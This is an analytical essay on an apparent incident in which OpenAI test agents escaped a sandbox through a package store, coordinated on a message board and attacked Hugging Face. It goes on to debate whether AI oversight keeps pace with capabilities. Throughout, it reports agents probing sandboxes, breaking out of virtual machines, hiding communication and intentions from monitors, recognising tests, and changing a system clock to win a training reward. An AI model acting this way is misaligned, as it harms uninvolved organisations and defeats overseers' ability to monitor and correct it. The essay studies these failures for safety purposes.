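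Models from Meta and Google were involved in similar incidents during tests by Irregular, the contractor that ITPro blamed for several misconfigurations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs with live internet access, or about 16% of runs if no run had more than one. OpenAI said incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

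In each of these cases, testers gave a capable model a task and misjudged what it could reach or what it would do to succeed. No criminal had to jailbreak the model. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the outside organisations would not have been harmed if nobody had run the test.

Capability tests are dangerous partly because testers remove safeguards, set very hard tasks and let the model work for a long time, which also makes the tests informative. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often agents attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions could make this more than 100 times rarer. But a test with the normal safeguards in place would not measure the model's maximum ability, so protection has to come mostly from the sandbox and from people watching it.

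### What earlier tests had missed

OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, in a sandbox that was safe only if they couldn't exploit flaws in the sandbox's own software. The models had no direct internet connection, but they could reach the package store, which could reach the internet. To find out whether the sandbox could contain the models, OpenAI needed to attack it with models at least as capable as those it was about to test there.

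Most safety tests also examine one agent at a time. On the message board, agents reached milestones that the investigators think even a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have reached alone. Some ran experiments to collect information for the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own task. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that accepted them passed parts of the work on.

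Being in a group seems to have made the agents more willing to take part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they wanted to help their "peers" and thought the research into cheating would be useful to everyone. Testers who tempt a single agent to hack a company learn little about how it would behave when hundreds of others are already doing it.

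The longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely the agent was to probe the sandbox and end up on the message board. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than customers can get. A shorter test might have ended while the same agents were still trying legitimate methods.

OpenAI could have learned some of this from its training records. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent found that it had unrestricted control of the computer and used that to change the time, and the training program rewarded it. This kind of probing became more common over one of the runs that produced the research model. Agents also began to share data they weren't supposed to. OpenAI discovered both trends only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

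### Small rates and large numbers

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some were failed attempts, and some occurred during red-teaming, when the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

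Even rare misbehaviour produces many incidents at this scale. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, 300,000 runs would produce 4,500 attempts. Anthropic emphasised that these were adversarial experiments in which the model couldn't solve the task without escaping, so the 1.5% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Escape attempts alone could account for tens of thousands of incidents only if there were well over half a million such runs, but Mills describes many other kinds of misbehaviour, including attempts to avoid monitors.

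The rate for a single agent is an even poorer guide when agents can communicate. If 300 agents each have an independent 1.5% chance of trying to escape, at least one will try about 99% of the time. If it succeeds, it can tell the other 299. In July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. The next day it found a way to make Hugging Face's server reveal data. After another agent reproduced this, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined the attack.

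Some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, according to Mills. The company attributes it to an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Although an attack this severe may well be unusual, the combination had already appeared during training in May, when agents with tasks they couldn't complete started leaving each other notes. OpenAI says it is difficult to make sure that every task in training runs of this size can be solved in the intended way.

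### Better monitoring and no live internet

After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the package store from the test environment. It also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions, which had focused mainly on the coding agents its employees used. OpenAI now wants this monitoring to cover every training run and test in which a model has tools.

OpenAI says this system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The new 30-minute deadline for dismissing an alert or pausing the work does more to prevent a repeat of that decision than better detection would.

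The monitoring also relies on models writing down what they intend. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that models don't always do so accurately, as Fortune (2026) pointed out when OpenAI announced the changes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

These measures didn't stop a model from getting limited internet access through the DNS fault on 20 September. OpenAI was already training its frontier models in what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web where they can practise searching and using applications. It paused that training until 1 October, and has kept the models off the live internet since. Campbell (2026) reported the policy on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Anthropic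 has also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

Before it restarted training, OpenAI had teams of its best hacking models attack its own research environment. The environment had to keep some outside connections open for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also broke out of virtual machines and found hidden ways to communicate between computers. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding it from the monitors.

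This is a good use of red-teaming. The flaws were in ordinary software, so engineers could patch them and test the patches. OpenAI also includes this kind of testing in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead. It accepts that more capable models may find weaknesses its current ones missed.

Keeping models offline makes tests less realistic, though, because a stored web page doesn't change or respond as a real one would. A model may therefore find it easier to tell that it isn't dealing with the real internet. Customers will also use the finished model online, where nobody will have observed it during training.

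Testers can also simulate the outside world and let a model attack the simulation. AISI did this using an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

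The two models had ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own test with bait. The tests used different tasks, so both results could be correct. Astra may have recognised OpenAI's bait. It is also better at hacking than Sol, so it could have completed more attacks in AISI's simulation even if Sol attempted as many. Anyone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the problem was largely solved.

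### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company misled the public about how safe its models were, and that it told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly but far fewer than tens of thousands, presumably because it counts only cases in which OpenAI lost control, not every questionable action.

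Bonta also alleges that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that it couldn't reliably contain them (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). He calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the disputed practices. The state still has to prove these allegations.

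OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. Other developers did have similar incidents, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI continued testing after it had evidence of a problem.

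### Did the system learn in time?

A defender of incremental oversight could regard the Hugging Face attack as a tolerable failure that people can learn from. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out within days, and the known damage was limited. OpenAI then published a detailed account, let outsiders read the agents' reasoning, and rebuilt its test environment at what it called "great cost". Anthropic found its own three breaches because the attack prompted it to look.

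But OpenAI had most of the warning it needed before anyone outside the company was hurt. Its staff knew about the message board on 27 June and the break-in on 5 July, and they restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It made major changes only after its agents had attacked a company that had never agreed to take part in the test.

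OpenAI responded much better in September than in July, when it restarted its tests two days after discovering a serious break-in. When a model got limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped its frontier training for 11 days, even though it has reported no serious harm to anyone from that escape. During the pause, it looked for further weaknesses itself rather than waiting for another agent to find them. One incident is weak evidence, but it suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to act on a warning before outsiders were harmed.

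Later incidents may be harder to reconstruct. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The investigators could reconstruct it largely because the agents wrote openly about cheating, falsifying records and recruiting each other. Astra, the next model OpenAI released, was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning.

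## Does oversight that improves step by step keep up with AI capabilities?

Critics of incremental oversight argue that developers can't count on future mistakes being as instructive as the Hugging Face attack, or on having time to learn from them before the next model arrives.

### What trial and error requires

People can improve a system by trial and error if they can notice its mistakes, survive them, undo them, and make corrections before the system changes too much for those corrections to apply. According to the critics, frontier AI may meet none of these conditions. A model that recognises tests can hide its faults. An attack with an engineered pathogen could kill a huge number of people, and nobody could undo that or recall the weights of an open model that had helped. A developer may also replace a model before outsiders have finished studying it. If the critics are right, working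 harder at the same cycle of testing and repair won't be enough.

The argument doesn't cover every fault. When a chatbot flatters its users, people notice, the harm is small, and the developer can retrain it. But a developer that uses the same process to prevent both flattery and help with making pathogens can't choose which of the two the next mistake will involve.

David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, an early British royal commission on the motor car worried most about dust from untarred roads. Collingridge wanted governments to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, not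 to give up on trial and error.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were slowing down, a mismatch he called the pacing problem. He made this argument in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early, limited evidence may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may happen before they act. How much this matters depends on how fast AI changes and how long it takes to gather the evidence.

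### How fast are capabilities growing?

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks and estimated that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161) and every 89 days since 2024.

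The choice of tasks also affects the estimated horizon. The revision raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the model was the same. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

These tasks are nearly too easy to measure recent models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

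METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the faster end of METR's January range.

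AISI estimated in December 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling at least once every eight months or so. The estimate relied on experts' guesses of how long each task would take a person. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up, driven by models trained to reason at length.

A doubling time of four to seven months is a fair summary of the METR data, but it may be getting shorter, at least at Anthropic. METR investigated the company from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's best guess is that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about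 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR also warns that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to score, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

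### How long does oversight take?

The best test of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology took about eight months from start to publication. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use language models, and the other half had only the internet. About 5% of those with language models (roughly four people) completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet (roughly five people).

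This is reassuring, though the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But the trial ran in mid-2025, and the leading companies had replaced the models the novices used by the time the results came out in February 2026.

A quicker test had produced a more worrying result. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with access to frontier models as for those using only the internet. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so the two results don't conflict. They illustrate the evidence dilemma, because a government that wanted the more realistic result had to wait for it.

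Reviewing documents is faster than running a trial, but the model can still be out of date by the time the review is finished. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated AI research in May. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised, among other things, a staff survey with a small sample, and said the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

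The criticism was a good one, because METR's investigation later found that kind of acceleration at Anthropic. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its list of time horizons on the review's date.

In August, Anthropic said in another risk report that its models had not yet sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by the time its models reach that threshold. METR's estimate for October was close to it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

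METR could reach its conclusion this quickly because it was working inside the company. Anthropic finished training runs for two unreleased models around the time of the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could include unreleased models in its data, while an outsider would have had to wait until they were released. Such access can save assessors months and give them better evidence.

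Laws take much longer. California's legislature began considering SB 1047 in February 2024. The governor vetoed it, and the law that followed took effect in January 2026 but doesn't require outside audits. The first audits under any of the three state laws are due in Illinois in 2028, at least 47 months after California's first bill.

A delay can also arise inside a company that watches its models closely. Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to how AI developers use agents to write their own code. Their example was a typical developer, pieced together from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that they found that when a company switches to a new model, its monitor keeps using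 the old model's behaviour as the standard until somebody updates the rules.

If updating a monitor's rules takes two weeks and a new model arrives every six weeks, the monitor is out of date a third of the time. If models arrive every three weeks, it is out of date two thirds of the time, even though the staff work just as fast.

Several of the weaknesses the researchers describe would get worse without anyone making an obviously bad decision, as staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that never caught anything, and review more code under the same requirements. Reviewers also read the agent's own explanation along with its code, which makes them more likely to accept its account. But the researchers worked from public descriptions, so they couldn't tell how often any of this happens. One of their methods also assumes that people are doing their best under pressure,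 so it doesn't suit an agent that deliberately games its controls.

### What a delay costs

The two measurements can be put together in one formula:

growth during a delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If a correction takes 12 months and the time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon grows 8-fold before the correction arrives. With a seven-month doubling time, it grows 3.3-fold. METR's interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives growth between 10.6-fold and 4.8-fold.

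| Example | Delay | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR measures one model's time horizon | 2 weeks | 1.1-fold | 1.05-fold |
| METR reviews Anthropic's February report | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| The biology trial, from start to publication | 8 months | 4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| A year-long delay | 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| From California's first bill to Illinois's first audits | 47 months | about 3,400-fold | about 105-fold |

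The last row is not a literal forecast, because a 12-hour horizon multiplied by 3,400 would be about 20 years of full-time work, and no trend is reliable that far ahead. The delays also differ in kind. Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028, but the auditors will examine the companies as they are then. The biology trial's delay recurs each time researchers repeat the trial on newer models.

The formula also weakens a common version of the critique, that oversight must fall further behind because capabilities grow exponentially. If a review always takes 12 months and the doubling time stays at seven months, the ratio between the newest model's horizon and that of the model in the latest review stays at 3.3, though a gap of that size may still be dangerous.

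The gap widens if development speeds up and reviews don't. Halving the doubling time squares the growth over a given period, so the 3.3-fold gap becomes nearly 11-fold. The critique therefore depends more on the acceleration at Anthropic than on growth being exponential. Rodriguez makes the same point about AI systems that help build their successors, since each generation leaves less time to check the last.

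### Why task length is not risk

An 8-fold increase in time horizon doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that tasks this unrealistic reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten humanity. Using METR's own list, he points out that the tasks involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. In real sabotage, a model would usually have to deal with other agents and face consequences for its mistakes.

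That goes too far for hacking, where a program either breaks in or doesn't, and where models with longer horizons have broken into harder targets. But the relationship between task length and harm is uneven. If an attack takes an expert 20 hours, increasing a model's horizon from one hour to eight may add little danger, while increasing it from 15 to 25 adds a lot. Harm also depends on the model's permissions and safeguards, which a developer can change overnight.

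The growth rate also depends on the required reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the length of task a model completes half the time rose about 2.4-fold, from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The length it completes 80% of the time rose only 1.4-fold, from 49 to 70 minutes. The intervals are wide enough that the true difference could be much smaller.

Comparing growth rates of unlike things can also mislead. In AISI's comparison of two systems, the expert time needed for a biology jailbreak rose 40-fold in six months, doubling about every five weeks. That doesn't show that safety is improving faster than capabilities. A fair comparison would need a measure of risk that covers both the model's abilities and its safeguards, and no such measure exists.

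### Gradual adoption and resilience

The best-known reply to the critics is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and people adopting those products. Benchmark scores can improve in weeks, but hospitals, banks and governments adopt AI more slowly because they have to change their procedures, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar speed, society will discover many faults while the stakes are still limited.

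Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the way to deal with surprises, much as Wildavsky did. A bank can check unusual payments whether a person or an AI wrote the fraudulent email that prompted them, and a company that makes DNA can screen its orders. These defences work even if every jailbreak succeeds. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands could make society more fragile, because people would be unprepared if the restrictions failed.

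There is some evidence that adoption is slow. After METR's result for Mythos Preview in May, the newsletter fasterplease argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a record on autonomy wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to AI. Hugging Face is a good recent example of resilience, since it detected hundreds of attacking agents and shut them out without knowing whose they were. Governments are adopting some of these defences, and Mowshowitz's *AI #196* includes a national policy on nucleic acid screening in its late-November news.

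But AI companies adopt AI quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, up 62% from September. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth a day. AI companies also run the most capable models on their own servers before anyone else does, and the Hugging Face attack started there, during a test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

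Gradual adoption therefore gives a hospital time to learn, but it gives OpenAI very little. The argument from resilience is stronger, though it is least convincing for a new pathogen, where screening has to work almost every time and an outbreak would do terrible damage before society recovered.

### Slower progress in real work

Another reply is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with records from inside companies. In those records, AI succeeds 80% of the time at real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted.

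A lower level alone would give only a limited amount of extra time, because a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 20 months at the fast rate and 35 at the slow one. Naam's claim about slower growth therefore matters more.

OpenAI's own data is mixed. In March, its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. This suggests that the length of tasks they can complete at this level of reliability doubles in less than seven months. The mixed results would be consistent with each other if agents are improving quickly at succeeding sometimes but slowly at succeeding nearly always.

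Which figure matters depends on the harm. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs high reliability, so Naam's figure is a good guide to how quickly AI will take over research, but an attacker who can retry for a few dollars may need only one success in ten.

Forecasts of slower progress have also done badly this year. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already looked much too conservative. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, another of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

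Naam suggests instead that much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from catching up with rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Most of the best evidence is redacted, so readers have little basis for deciding between these views.

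### Testers that improve with the models

Developers can also answer that AI models can speed up testing. Each new model can attack the next, write variations on known jailbreaks and look for weaknesses in the test environment, as OpenAI's models did in September. If testing speeds up as fast as development, the delay shrinks along with the doubling time and the gap stays the same.

This is a good answer for searching and repairing, where a program can check the result, but a much weaker one for deciding what to look for. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised and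 that much more work of this kind was needed.

Human judgement then limits how much automation can help. Suppose a safety review takes 12 weeks, nine for running tests and three for people to design them and interpret the results. If agents ran the tests ten times faster, the review would still take almost four weeks, and even infinitely fast agents couldn't get it below three. To keep making reviews faster, a developer has to hire more people who can do the remaining work or find ways to automate it too.

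OpenAI has been adding people to safety and alignment work, and the working time its researchers recorded on it grew by 77% from January to September. Most of the recent growth came after the July attack. At the January-to-September rate, recorded time would double about every ten months. That is fast for any organisation, but slower than the growth in METR's time horizons.

A problem from the Oxford and SaferAI analysis also applies to automated testing. When agents write both a company's code and the tests for it, the tests can have the same blind spots as the agents. Using a rival's model as the tester would help if the two models don't share those blind spots. Human attention may be most needed for testing whether the automated testers can be trusted.

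### Slowing down on purpose

The critics' main remedy is for developers to slow down if oversight can't keep up. An open letter argued for this in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies coordinate the pace of development and that governments then cooperate. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, supported his call, according to The Indian Express. President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it.

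Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over its own safety concerns. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra gives his argument some support. But a company that delays alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. Anthropic gave that as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, and it went on completing training runs in September and October, as one would expect if no single company can stop without losing ground to rivals.

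Congress could impose a slowdown on everyone, but Trump would probably veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. He cites polling in which 67% of Americans say that AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but doubts that Congress will act without another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, the slowdown that critics want would also depend on surviving a mistake and learning from it.

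Companies would also need a way to tell whether everyone was slowing down. OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity in the first stage of training, according to Mowshowitz. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. It is easy to calculate but would not reflect much of the recent progress, which has come from later training that rewards models for solving problems. A company could hold perplexity steady and still make its model much better at hacking.

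In the delay formula, slowing development has the same effect as speeding up oversight. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, growth during a 12-month delay would fall from 8-fold to 2.8-fold, the same as if the delay were cut to six months. OpenAI's pauses in August and September were much smaller slowdowns. They covered only some of the company's work and lasted 25 days in total, during which a horizon that doubles every four months would grow by about 15%.

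Those pauses were still worthwhile, because OpenAI used them to attack and repair its training environment. A slowdown achieves much less if the tests stay the same, because a misaligned model that recognises a test will pass it however often the developer repeats it. After an extra year of such testing, the developer might be more confident without having better evidence that the model is safe.

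Wiblin wants to use the time to test what models are like, check the companies' work and improve alignment techniques. Eight months would be enough to repeat the biology trial on current models, and in a few months auditors could practise on models trained to hide a fault whenever they detect a test. A slowdown agreement could specify such work and make faster development depend on the results. OpenAI did something similar in September when it made better safeguards a condition for resuming its training, though it judged for itself whether they were good enough.

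The agreement would also have to include developers of open models, which are only months behind closed ones at hacking. If only the leading companies slowed down, others could use a year's pause to catch up, and might then release the weights of less thoroughly tested models.
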